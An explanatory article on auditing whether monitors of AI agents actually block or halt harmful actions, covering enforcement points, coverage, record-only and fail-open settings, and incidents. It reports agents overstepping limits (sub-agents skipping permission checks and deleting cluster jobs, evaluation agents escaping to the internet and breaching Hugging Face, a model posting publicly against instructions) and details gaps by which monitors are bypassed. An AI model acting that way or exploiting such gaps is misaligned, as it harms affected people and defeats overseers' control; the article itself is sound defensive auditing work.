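# Auditing whether AI agent monitoring systems are connected to enforcement actions

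## What a monitor, a flag, a block and a halt are

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands or sending messages. Companies that run agents often also run a monitor, which is a rule, a classifier or a second model that reviews the agent's actions. A flag is the monitor's verdict that an action or a session is suspicious. Whether a flag stops anything depends on other software and on people. Auditing whether flags lead to enforcement is separate from measuring how well the monitor recognises danger.

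A monitor can flag a harmful action without stopping it. In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to clear out old test data. The agent picks the wrong database and issues a command that deletes the customer records. The monitor correctly classifies the command as destructive and outside the task, and a red warning appears on a dashboard two seconds later. The deletion takes four seconds, but the engineer on duty doesn't open the dashboard for forty minutes. This would still count as a success in a report on the monitor's accuracy.

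### From a tool call to a halt

The model inside an agent cannot delete a database by itself. It produces a tool call, a structured request to use a tool with certain arguments, and other software has to execute it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page in the developer documentation for its Claude models, states that the model never runs anything on its own. The software around the model that passes its tool calls on for execution is the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* also distinguishes the model, which can express the intent to call a tool, from the harness, which executes the call, though it notes that some products use "harness" for everything except the model.

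Software can refuse the deletion only between the request and its execution. A place where software can still refuse a request is called an enforcement point, and who controls it varies by tool. When a tool runs on the developer's own machines, the developer's harness receives the request before the tool runs. Anthropic runs some other tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and those operations have usually finished before the developer's application receives any record of them. A developer's monitor that reads those records can report an operation but can't refuse it.

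Monitors work in very different ways. The one in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) is a set of small Python functions that check the arguments of a tool call against the state of a database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that compares what a coding agent is about to do with what the user asked for. These differences matter a lot for accuracy but much less for whether a monitor is connected to enforcement, since either kind produces a verdict that something else has to act on.

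An enforcement action is any change to what the agent can do that is made because of a flag. The two main kinds are the block, which prevents one action from being executed, and the halt, which stops the agent's whole run, including the processes it has started. When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode flags an action, the software blocks it and tells the agent why, and the agent carries on, looking for a safer way to do the task. Only after three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, does the software stop the model and turn to the human user, or terminate the process if there is no user interface. Even this may not be a halt, because, as Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation*, a program the agent has launched may keep running after the agent stops, and the agent may already have delegated work to another agent or scheduled some for later.

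A pause is a useful intermediate form. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for long-running agents that can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews it and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, software that intercepts each tool call and either allows it, blocks it or marks it as pending until a human reviews it. A pending call waits even if nobody is looking, whereas the deletion in the invented case went ahead while nobody was watching the dashboard.

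Some definitions of monitoring include a connection to enforcement. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses "real-time failure detection" for automated systems that track an agent's behaviour, flag anomalies, and then either halt execution or escalate to a person, so a dashboard that nobody is required to watch would probably not meet this definition.

### Four links and their product

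A monitoring system stops a harmful action only if four things happen in order:

1. The action passes through the monitor, so that the monitor sees it.
2. The monitor flags it.
3. A person or a program decides to stop it.
4. The block or halt takes effect in time, before the harm occurs.

The probability that the system stops a harmful action is the product of four conditional probabilities:

P(stopped) = P(seen) × P(flagged | seen) × P(decision to stop | flagged) × P(in time | decision to stop)

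The vertical bar means "given", and each term assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The third term, for example, is the share of harmful actions that lead to a decision to stop, among those the monitor both saw and flagged. Suppose the four values are 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80. Their product is about 0.41, so the system stops about 41% of all harmful actions, although its monitor flags 90% of those it sees.

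Of 1,000 harmful actions in the example, 50 never reach the monitor and another 95 reach it but are not flagged. Of the 855 it flags, 342 go ahead because no person or program decides to stop them, and about 103 more because the stop comes too late. The remaining 410 or so are stopped in time. A perfect detector would raise the overall figure only from 41% to about 46%, because the other three links would still let harmful actions through. Raising the third value, the share of flagged actions that a person or program decides to stop, from 0.60 to 0.90 would bring it to about 62% with the original detector.

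The formula is the chain rule of probability, so it doesn't assume that the links are independent. But it can give a wrong result when the four values come from separate measurements. The first value has to be the share of *harmful* actions that pass through the monitor. Coverage, the share of all the agent's actions that do, may be 95% while the dangerous ones cluster in the remaining 5%. Likewise, the share of all alerts that lead to a stop is the wrong value for the third link if most alerts are false alarms that reviewers rightly dismiss. The formula also describes only a single action. An agent that needs ten steps to do damage gives the monitor several chances to catch it, but a monitor that misses the first step may miss the others for the same reason, so multiplying the miss rates together can make the overall miss rate look too low.

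Each link can fail while the others work. For the first link, *guardscope* (2026), a measurement study of controls on running agents, lists 15 paths by which a model's decision can reach the outside world and classifies each action as checked by the control, bypassing it, or prevented. When the third link fails, the cause is often human. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) observes that someone still has to review what automated systems flag, and that security analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day, routinely miss critical ones.

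The third link can also fail in software, and one experiment isolates it. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) separates the probability of detection from the probability of enforcement, then changes only whether a flag aborts the run. Attacks on the agents succeeded 48.3% of the time with this setting off and 10.8% with it on. All the remaining successes came from runs of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in which flags never triggered a halt. In a larger sweep of 200 tasks, one model's attack success rate stayed at 31.7% with enforcement on, because its flags were in a form that the next program could not parse.

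These numbers don't fit the paper's simple model very well. The model predicted that nearly every attack would succeed without enforcement and about 29% would succeed with it, so other factors must also have been defeating attacks. But the comparison uses the same detector with and without enforcement, and connecting that detector to a stop has a large effect.

### What a published detection rate measures

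Developers publish figures for the second link far more readily than for the others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mainly compares the auto-mode classifier with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. As a sensible precaution, no dangerous command could run in the test environment whatever the tester answered, so the experiment measured only verdicts. It didn't show how many commands in ordinary use reach the classifier, or whether a refusal arrives in time.

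Even as a measure of the second link, a detection rate applies only to the test set that produced it. Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode reports a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. That is about nine missed actions, and with so small a sample, a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The later miss rate was 7% on a set of synthetic attacks, and Anthropic warns against reading that as the miss rate on real traffic.

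The figures are still useful. In auto mode, a flag from the classifier is itself a denial, so the detection rate should be close to the stop rate for actions that reach the classifier. But many actions don't reach it. File reads skip it, and so do edits inside the project directory, on the grounds that users can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of a file. In one case, a flag also doesn't block anything. When a subagent (a helper to which the main agent has delegated work) returns its results, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, but a flag at that point only adds a warning before the results. An auditor therefore can't determine from the classifier's detection rate whether a given flag will block an action or only add a warning.

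Google DeepMind comes closer to measuring the whole chain. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) names three metrics for the company's internal agents: coverage, recall (the fraction of misaligned behaviours that the monitor catches) and time-to-response. These correspond fairly well to the first, second and fourth links. The third needs its own count, because an average response time that covers only answered flags can be short even when many flags were never answered.

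In the invented case, the first two links worked perfectly and the third failed, as it would in record-only mode, where the monitor logs its verdict but the action proceeds regardless. An auditor can't infer this failure from the monitor's accuracy. The direct way to check for it is a proof test, which means triggering the monitor on purpose to see whether the action stops.

### Review before execution and review afterwards

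The fourth link depends heavily on when the review happens. In review before execution, the harness holds the tool call until the verdict arrives. A slow verdict delays the action, but it is almost certain to come in time if the harness actually holds the call. In review after execution, the action runs first, and the monitor or a person examines the record seconds or days later. The fourth value for that action is zero unless the harm takes a while to unfold.

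A person who watches an agent work falls somewhere in between. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which draws on interviews with developers, distinguishes real-time monitoring, which includes pausing and stopping an agent in the middle of a task, from post hoc review, which means checking and correcting its output at the end. When tasks were small, developers often just glanced at the running agent or didn't watch it at all. Someone who sees a command appear in the log as it runs is too late to prevent it, but may be able to stop the next one.

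Holding every action until it is checked slows the agent, though a fast rule-based check adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, compared with the one to thirty seconds that a language model typically takes to respond. They also report false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. A check by a second language model takes longer, and human review takes much longer. Shah and Flynn therefore accept delayed transcript review and quick repair for low-risk, reversible actions, but call for blocking particularly high-risk actions before execution.

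Delayed review has several uses, and learning is probably the most important. Shah and Flynn describe a prototype that reviewed a million coding tasks after the fact and passed its findings to people. Most of the flagged events came from agents that had misread an instruction or been overeager, and the findings helped the team build a live monitor for another agent. Delayed review also lets people repair some damage. For example, a developer who finds a bad edit can restore the old version of the file. It can also stop later actions. If the agent in the invented case had gone on to delete the backups an hour later, the engineer who opened the dashboard after forty minutes could have saved them.

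That engineer could not have saved the database. Partnership on AI counts deleting or overwriting data as irreversible, along with financial transactions and sent messages. A good backup would reduce the harm from a deletion, which is a reason to judge reversibility by what the company can restore. Some damage also goes unnoticed until it is hard to repair. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* blocked actions that would have silently corrupted the database and made the task unrecoverable, so agents completed a larger share of tasks.

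Even a fast response may achieve little once an agent's action has had effects outside the company's systems. During internal use, one of OpenAI's models posted a technique for training language models faster to a public code repository, despite instructions to share results only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several outside participants in the same public benchmark had already seen it and used the technique, and six successive record-setting entries cite it.

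## Whether the monitor sits where it can block, and is set to block

An auditor has to find out early whether the monitor could have blocked a harmful action. That depends on where the monitor sits in the software and on its settings. Position is the first thing to check, because no setting lets a monitor block an action that runs without waiting for its output.

### What a monitor can enforce

Computer security had a theory of this long before AI agents existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), James Anderson's report for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a running program to use data, devices or other programs against the permissions of the program's user. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. The system must invoke it on every access, the programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it, and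 it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, which later writers usually call verifiability.

Coverage measures how nearly an agent's monitor meets the first condition. For the second, the auditor checks that the account the agent runs under can't change the monitor's settings or stop its process. The gate can meet the third condition even when the verdict comes from a language model, which nobody can test completely, because the gate is a separate piece of software. It holds each tool call until it receives an explicit "allow", and it can be a few dozen lines of code that an engineer reads in an afternoon.

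Fred Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps one at a time and end the program before a forbidden one. The rule has to judge each execution by itself, without comparing it to other executions that might have happened. And every violation has to become definite at some particular step. Write σ for an execution, meaning a sequence of steps that may go on forever, and P(σ) for "σ complies with the rule". Then the second requirement is:

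If P(σ) is false, some finite beginning τ of σ exists such that P(τρ) is false for every continuation ρ.

Rules of this form are called safety properties. "Never delete a table outside the test database" is one, because the first such deletion permanently violates it. "Eventually restore every table that was deleted by mistake" is not a safety property, because at any given moment a missing table might still be restored later. Monitoring can't replace the backup procedure that a company needs to meet this second rule.

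Schneider's monitors end the whole execution after a violation, which corresponds to a halt. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also suppress a single action and let the program continue, which is closer to a block.

A rule must be a safety property to be enforceable, but that is not sufficient, because Schneider's model assumes that the monitor can prevent any step it sees. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) drops that assumption and distinguishes actions the monitor can control from actions it can only observe. For a rule to be enforceable, any history that complies with it must also still comply after an action that the monitor can only observe. Otherwise the program can reach a point where the next event breaks the rule and the monitor cannot stop it.

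A standard example of an event that nobody can control is the passing of time. Suppose a company requires a person to review every flagged session within ten minutes. Software can't enforce this because it can't stop the clock or make the person look. But it can control whether tool calls run, so it can enforce a similar rule under which the harness refuses all further tool calls from a flagged session after ten minutes without a review. Many written policies on agent oversight probably need similar rewriting before a program could enforce them.

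Whether an action is controllable also depends on where the monitor is. When an agent asks to run a script, a monitor in the harness can refuse the request. If the script then makes thirty network requests, the harness can't control them and usually can't observe them. A proxy that carries the machine's network traffic can refuse each one. The same rule ("send nothing to outside addresses") may therefore be enforceable at one position but not at another, even with the same detector.

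### Five places to refuse an action

Software can refuse an agent's action in the harness, in a tool gateway, in the operating system, on the network, or at the service that checks the agent's credentials. A tool gateway is a server that stands between agents and the company's tools and forwards the calls it permits.

| Enforcement point | What it can refuse | What it doesn't reach |
|---|---|---|
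| Harness | Tool calls that the model makes through this harness | Later behaviour of a program the agent has started; tools on the model provider's servers; agents in other harnesses |
| Tool gateway | Calls to the tools registered behind it | Shell commands; services that the agent can contact directly |
| Operating system | File access and new processes, including those of programs the agent has started | What a remote service does with a request it accepts |
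| Network | Connections to addresses outside a permitted list | Local changes; harmful requests to a permitted address |
| Credentials | Operations for which the agent's account lacks permission | Anything the account may do |

A monitor has the most context when it sits near the model. In the invented case of the deleted customer records, a monitor in the harness could have compared the user's request with the name of the database. A gateway could have read the delete command. A monitor in the operating system would have recorded only an ordinary database program opening a connection, and a network monitor would have recorded only a connection to a permitted address.

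If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete from the customer database, its credentials would have blocked the deletion without any detection. Credentials are usually a fixed limit rather than a response to a flag, although a company can also have a flag revoke the account's access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Narrow credentials reduce the potential damage even if nobody notices the failure.

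Relying on one point is risky because each leaves something uncovered. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company's cybersecurity evaluations had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic found this after its models had gained access to outside systems during tests. When the configuration was wrong, no monitor was in place that could intervene in real time.

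To check whether a monitor is positioned to block a tool call, an auditor reads the code path from the model's output to the tool and looks for the line where execution waits for the monitor's verdict. If the harness sends the monitor a copy of the call and continues without waiting, the monitor is only an observer, even if it is labeled differently in the architecture diagram. Reading this one path doesn't show how many other paths exist.

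### Listing the routes and computing coverage

It is better to list the paths by starting from an effect that would matter, such as the deletion of customer records, and asking the engineers who run the affected system how an agent's output could lead to it. For a coding agent, they might name a database tool behind the gateway, a shell command, a script that a scheduler runs at night, a code change that takes effect after merging, and a sub-agent with a different set of tools. Starting from the agent's list of tools could miss some of these paths, because that list comes from the harness's configuration, which contains only what somebody registered there.

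For each route, the auditor records the enforcement point, its current setting, what happens there on an error, and the evidence for each. Some routes have no monitor but are still closed, for instance because the account lacks permission. The three classes in *guardscope* (checked, bypassing or prevented) fit this list well.

To compute coverage, the auditor needs a record of agent actions from a system other than the monitor, because the monitor's own log contains only what reached it. This record could be the database's audit log, the cloud provider's log of account activity, or the operating system's record of processes. The denominator is the number of entries that trace back to an agent, and the numerator is how many of those actions the monitor logged a verdict on before they ran. Matching the two logs works much better when they share an identifier for each call, because matching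 by time and account name produces errors when many agents run at once.

Here is an invented week of changes that agents made to one database:

| Route | All changes | Checked before running | Deletions | Deletions checked before running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database tool behind the gateway | 9,500 | 9,500 | 12 | 12 |
| Shell commands | 400 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Scheduled scripts | 100 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
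| Total | 10,000 | 9,600 | 40 | 16 |

Coverage is 96% for all changes but 40% for deletions. If deletions are the harmful actions, 40% is the better estimate of P(seen), the first link of the chain. If the monitor on shell commands is also in record-only mode, only the 12 deletions through the gateway could have been blocked, so even a perfect detector would stop at most 30% of deletions. That 30% is worth reporting separately, as blocking coverage, because a company can raise ordinary coverage a lot without being able to block any more actions.

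The method can miss a route that nobody has listed. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when it looked for evaluation runs in which its models could have reached the internet. According to its account of the incidents, the first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts found by an AI agent. The scan's result was accurate for those transcripts, but the agent's search had missed transcripts of other runs with internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

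### Coverage of Anthropic's internal agents

Few companies publish coverage figures. The most detailed are in Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026*, which assesses the dangers posed by the company's models. The report describes two offline monitors, which read records of the company's internal AI use after the event. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's reading of the document, gives the sampling rates.

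The first monitor reads only the model's output. It covers all output with extended thinking (a long written-out chain of reasoning) from the most common agent harnesses, and 5% of other such output with signs of tool use. The second also reads the prompt. It covers 25% of the potentially consequential tool calls from common coding harnesses, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all remaining traffic, though not consistently. It also reviews whatever the first monitor flags. This scheme covers most internal users, but not all.

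A small sample is good for finding habits and poor at catching single events. If the software samples each call independently with probability p, the chance that the monitor sees at least one of n harmful calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A monitor that samples 0.2% of calls has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of a hundred harmful calls, and about an even chance if there are 350. At 25%, three harmful calls give it a 58% chance. At the lower rate, a mistake that agents make a thousand times a day will probably show up on the first day, but one that happens once a day has about an even chance of showing up within a year, and a single database deletion will almost certainly go unseen.

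All of this sampling is review after execution, so it doesn't add to blocking coverage. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report puts asynchronous monitoring and blocking interventions under separate headings. The blocking interventions include sandboxes (isolated environments with limited access), AI review of code changes, and classifiers that block.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to the monitors skipping steps in which the agent calls no tool, on the theory that such steps can't do harm. He argues that a company should never exempt anything completely from review, even if it can't think of what would go wrong. The theory seems sound for files and databases, but less so for what an agent tells its user, who may act on it. Reviewing a small random sample of all steps would test this assumption with little effort. The 0.02% sample of all traffic might come close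 to this if it ran consistently.

Anderson's condition about tampering is also relevant, because the August report acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. The public version omits the details. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system and reported several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

### The sub-agents that nobody was monitoring

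One incident in the August report happened entirely outside this coverage. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's AI use, and the offline monitors didn't cover it either. Old instructions led the main agent to start sub-agents with an option that skips permission checks. The sub-agents weren't monitored either, and one deleted a large number of jobs (programs running or waiting to run on the cluster).

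People found out when they noticed the jobs were gone. They had received no alert because nothing was in a position to raise one. Anthropic thinks the deletion was an accident and that the agent meant to remove nothing but jobs of its own. Without a monitoring record, the company can't confirm this.

Position and settings both failed here. The option to skip permissions removed the harness check that might have refused the deletion, and the missing coverage left Anthropic without a record from which to reconstruct what happened. If the company's explanation is right, the account also had permission to delete jobs that weren't the agent's own, so a narrower credential would have limited the damage even without a monitor. Coverage figures computed from AI usage logs would miss this kind of gap, because an employee whose use goes unlogged is absent from both the numerator and the denominator.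 The cluster's own record of deleted jobs would be a better starting point.

By the time of the August report, Anthropic had blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping the checks. Offline monitoring still didn't extend to every employee or to all use of sensitive clusters. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had expanded offline monitoring to most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents. It was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The expanded monitoring makes it more likely that someone will learn of a similar deletion from a monitor, but only the new controls could make such a deletion easier to prevent.

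The changes to evaluations went further. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but mostly it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has now deployed a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags a tool call, the software blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for higher-risk training environments. Most training there has resumed, but some environments remain paused until people have reviewed them or an updated classifier is ready. Anthropic also asks outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to run a monitor that ends the exercise when a model leaves its permitted scope.

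### Settings that turn a block into a record

A monitor placed where it can block actions may still be set only to log them. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on a cluster of machines, is a useful first example because it separates several settings that other products combine. Its admission policies are rules that the cluster's central server applies to a request before carrying it out. They apply to requests from both people and AI agents, so a company whose agents manage a cluster can use them as an enforcement point.

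The Kubernetes documentation on validating admission policies describes three things that must be set correctly for a policy to block requests. First, a policy has no effect until an administrator creates a binding, a separate object that applies the policy to some part of the cluster. Second, the binding specifies what happens when a request violates the policy. "Deny" refuses the request, "Warn" returns a warning to the requester, and "Audit" adds a note to the log. A binding with only "Audit" is in record-only mode. Third, a failure policy determines what happens when the server can't evaluate the policy. "Ignore" lets the request through, while "Fail" treats the error like a violation, so the binding's action applies.

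The third setting, the failure policy, covers only errors, and even then the outcome depends on the binding. Its name may lead an auditor who finds it set to "Fail" to conclude wrongly that the cluster refuses violations. With "Fail" and "Audit" together, the server logs both violations and errors and lets all of the requests through.

So the auditor should list the policies and their bindings from the running cluster, since the files in the company's code repository may not match it. The auditor should also check the scope of each binding, because a binding can exclude the part of the cluster where the agents work. Admission control checks requests that change something but not requests that only read, so it won't stop an agent from reading data it shouldn't. It also doesn't cover programs that start directly on a machine without going through the central server. Kubernetes publishes a page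 on the ways to bypass that server, which the auditor can use to list these routes.

Record-only mode is useful for testing a new rule. New rules nearly always catch some harmless requests, so a team that watches one for two weeks before enforcing it will break fewer things. But nothing forces the trial to end. If the rule stays in record-only mode after the trial period, the setting is a standing bypass, and the company should document it as a decision with an owner and an end date.

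Cloud content filters, which are classifiers that a cloud provider runs on a language model's inputs and outputs, have similar modes. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails has a detect mode, which reports what the filter found and takes no action. Microsoft lets customers of its Azure OpenAI service set some filters to annotate text without blocking it. Amazon's ApplyGuardrail function also lets developers call the filter separately from the model. It returns a verdict on whatever text the developer submits, and the developer's own code has to act on it. If that code only logs the verdict and continues, nothing is blocked, even when every filter is set to block.

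For these filters, the auditor inspects the configuration attached to the deployment that the agents actually use, and the code that handles the response. The auditor also needs to check whether the filter reads the arguments of tool calls. A filter designed for hateful or violent prose may not flag a command that deletes a database, in which case it is listed as coverage but doesn't protect against such commands.

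### Checks that run alongside the agent

A check that can stop the agent may still finish too late to prevent an action. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, includes guardrails, which are checks that stop the run when they detect a problem. By default, guardrails on the user's input run in parallel with the agent to avoid making the user wait. According to OpenAI's documentation, the agent may already have executed tools by the time the guardrail cancels it. In the invented case, a guardrail that needs two seconds would finish too late to prevent a delete command that the agent issues after one. If developers set the parallel option to false, the agent starts only after the check has finished.

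Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Tool guardrails run around each call to a developer-defined function, where an auditor would want them, but they don't apply to tools hosted by OpenAI or to the built-in tools for running shell commands and operating a computer.

An auditor can search the code for each guardrail and check its type and whether it is set to run in parallel with the agent. A triggered guardrail raises an exception, an error signal that the surrounding program has to handle, so the next step is to trace the exception to where the program catches it. Some programs may catch it, log it and start the run again. Reading the code can't show whether a parallel check or the agent finishes first in practice, because that depends on how long each takes under real load.

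Streaming creates the same problem for content filters. Amazon and Microsoft both offer an asynchronous mode that sends the model's output to the application immediately and the filter's verdict afterward. A person reading a chat may see a few sentences before the application removes them. With an agent, a complete tool call might reach the harness before the verdict does, and the harness would not wait for the verdict unless the developer had programmed it to.

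### When the monitor crashes or times out

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach hooks, which are their own programs that the harness runs at set points. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it, but one that runs afterward can only return feedback. A hook that the user has set to run in the background can also only return feedback, because the action doesn't wait for its result.

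A hook that crashes can let through a call it was meant to block. Every program returns a number when it finishes, called an exit code, which by convention is 0 for success and 1 for a general failure. In Claude Code, a hook blocks a tool call by returning 2, or by returning 0 with a structured message that denies the call. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, the harness treats 1 as a non-blocking error and proceeds with the action. A hook written in Python returns 1 when it crashes, so if an update removes a library the hook needs, the hook crashes on every call and the harness lets every call through. Hooks that consult a web server have the same weakness, since a failed connection or a time-out counts as a non-blocking error.

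A developer can make such a hook fail closed by wrapping it in a small script that changes every nonzero exit code to 2. The wrapper also needs its own time limit, shorter than the harness's, so that it can return a refusal before the harness times out the wrapper.

To audit hooks, an auditor collects the settings at every level (company, user and project), checks which tools each hook matches, and reads each script for its exit codes. A hook that matches only the file-editing tool won't run when the agent changes a file with a shell command. Central settings deserve particular attention because users can switch off their own hooks but not those an administrator has set centrally. This partly meets Anderson's condition about tampering. Inspection is least reliable for finding hooks that crash. A correct script may still crash on laptops that lack a library it needs, and only a test that triggers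 the hook on those laptops would reveal the problem.

Microsoft's content filter also fails open. According to the Azure OpenAI documentation, if the filtering system is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The response has the normal success status code and an error message in the filter results field, so an application that checks only the status code will treat unfiltered text as filtered. An auditor can check whether the application's code reads this field and count how often the error appears in stored responses.

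Kubernetes, by contrast, can consult an outside program through an admission webhook, in addition to applying built-in rules, and in the current version it refuses the request by default if the program doesn't answer. The default wait is ten seconds, and the failure policy setting controls what happens after that. A cluster set up long ago may have kept the opposite setting, which was the default in an earlier version. Defaults change in the other products too, so an auditor should record the version next to each setting.

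If the monitor fails closed, all the agents stop whenever it goes down, and engineers will come under pressure to disconnect it if it is unreliable. In a cluster, a webhook that refuses every request can also block the repair that would restore it. If the monitor fails open, the agents keep working, but their actions go unchecked while it is down. If 0.5% of checks time out, and harmful actions are no more likely than others to be among them, the monitor flags only 0.5% fewer harmful actions. The loss could be larger because time-outs probably cluster during outages and in long sessions, where the monitor has more text to read.

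During an outage, a sensible compromise is to let actions such as reading a file or editing a draft proceed without a verdict, but hold dangerous ones, such as deletions and payments, until the monitor is working again. This works only if the software can recognise dangerous kinds of action without the monitor, for example from the tool's name.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex normally runs commands inside a sandbox and asks the user for approval to go beyond it, for instance to write outside the project or reach the network. With a feature called auto-review turned on, a second AI agent decides on these requests instead of the user. Each request waits for the reviewer's decision before it runs. Auto-review fails closed, meaning that the software refuses the request if the reviewer times out or returns something the software can't read.

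Actions that the sandbox already permits don't go to the reviewer. The reviewer may therefore cover only a small share of all actions, which isn't necessarily a fault, because the operating system enforces the limits on the rest. But an auditor has to inspect the sandbox and the reviewer together. If the sandbox's permissions are generous, the reviewer has little to review, and if the user has configured Codex never to ask for approval, it receives no requests. The settings file shows both the permissions and the approval setting, but the auditor has to inspect the machine to find out whether the permitted folders contain anything valuable.

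### The switch that turned off blocking and logging

The other case from Anthropic's August report concerns a filter on a chat model, but an agent's monitor could have the same fault. Anthropic runs classifiers to block conversations that might help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

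The cause was a configuration switch, intended only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging of the classifiers' verdicts. That is worse than record-only mode, in which someone reading the log can at least see what the monitor would have stopped. Because the flagged traffic left no trace in any review system, staff could not have learned from the usual reports that a control was missing.

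Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, so it could review them later. It had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The result is fairly reassuring about these contractors but less informative about the original classifiers, because a different model marked the transcripts.

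The gap was open when Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February. The Next Web notes that the report hadn't counted the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so inspecting the routes it did list more carefully wouldn't have revealed the gap. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the February risk from very low to low, and it now thinks it more likely that there are similar faults it doesn't know about.

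An auditor could have caught this problem by counting flags. According to the later review, red-teamers produced 378 high-risk transcripts on these platforms, and Anthropic's own teams produced another 757. The original classifiers would presumably have flagged a good share of them, but there were no flags on record.

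## From an alert to a person's decision to stop

Unless software blocks the action automatically, a flag has to reach a person who can stop the agent. It usually passes through filtering, triage and escalation first.

In filtering, software discards duplicates and likely false alarms and ranks what remains. In triage, a reviewer reads the remaining alerts and picks out the possible emergencies. In escalation, these go to people with more knowledge or authority, sometimes through a page, which is an alert that rings their phones at any hour. Then somebody decides whether to stop the agent.

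A company can allow an agent to be stopped at any of these steps. The classifier that Anthropic now runs on high-risk evaluations ends the task without human approval. A company can also let the triage reviewer pause a session, let the on-call engineer end a run, or reserve the decision for the manager who owns the work. If only the manager may stop the agent, it keeps running while the alert is escalated.

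The third link of the chain, the probability that a flag on a harmful action leads to a decision to stop, is therefore itself a product:

P(decision to stop | flagged) = P(alert reaches a person | flagged) × P(person sees the danger | alert reaches them) × P(someone orders a stop | person sees the danger)

Suppose the filters pass on 90% of the flags on harmful actions, reviewers recognise the danger in 80% of those, and someone orders a stop in 83% of those recognised cases. The product is about 0.60, the value the earlier example used for the whole link. An auditor needs the three values separately, because a better filter won't help much if reviewers see the danger and nobody orders a stop.

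### OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were meant to have no internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes in unusual detail how OpenAI handled alerts about its own agents. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the breach.

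| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they decided | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Disallowed internet access by agents | No halt on record | Not named |
| 27 June | Security alert about scanning of the internal network | The evaluation need not stop | On-call response staff advised |
| 5 July | Alert after a shared service failed | Take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials | Incident responders |
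| 7 July | A rebuilt service | Resume cybersecurity evaluations | Not named |
| 11–13 July | No alert that OpenAI acted on before 19 July | None | Nobody |

The service was Artifactory, which supplied the agents with software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent accessing the internet when it shouldn't have and posting on a message board that agents had improvised inside Artifactory. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention anyone escalating this to the people who handle security incidents. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

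The alert of 27 June, which came from a general cybersecurity tool, got much further. Responders correctly traced the activity to an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit software vulnerabilities. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In terms of the formula, the alert reached people who understood much of what was happening, but nobody ordered a stop.

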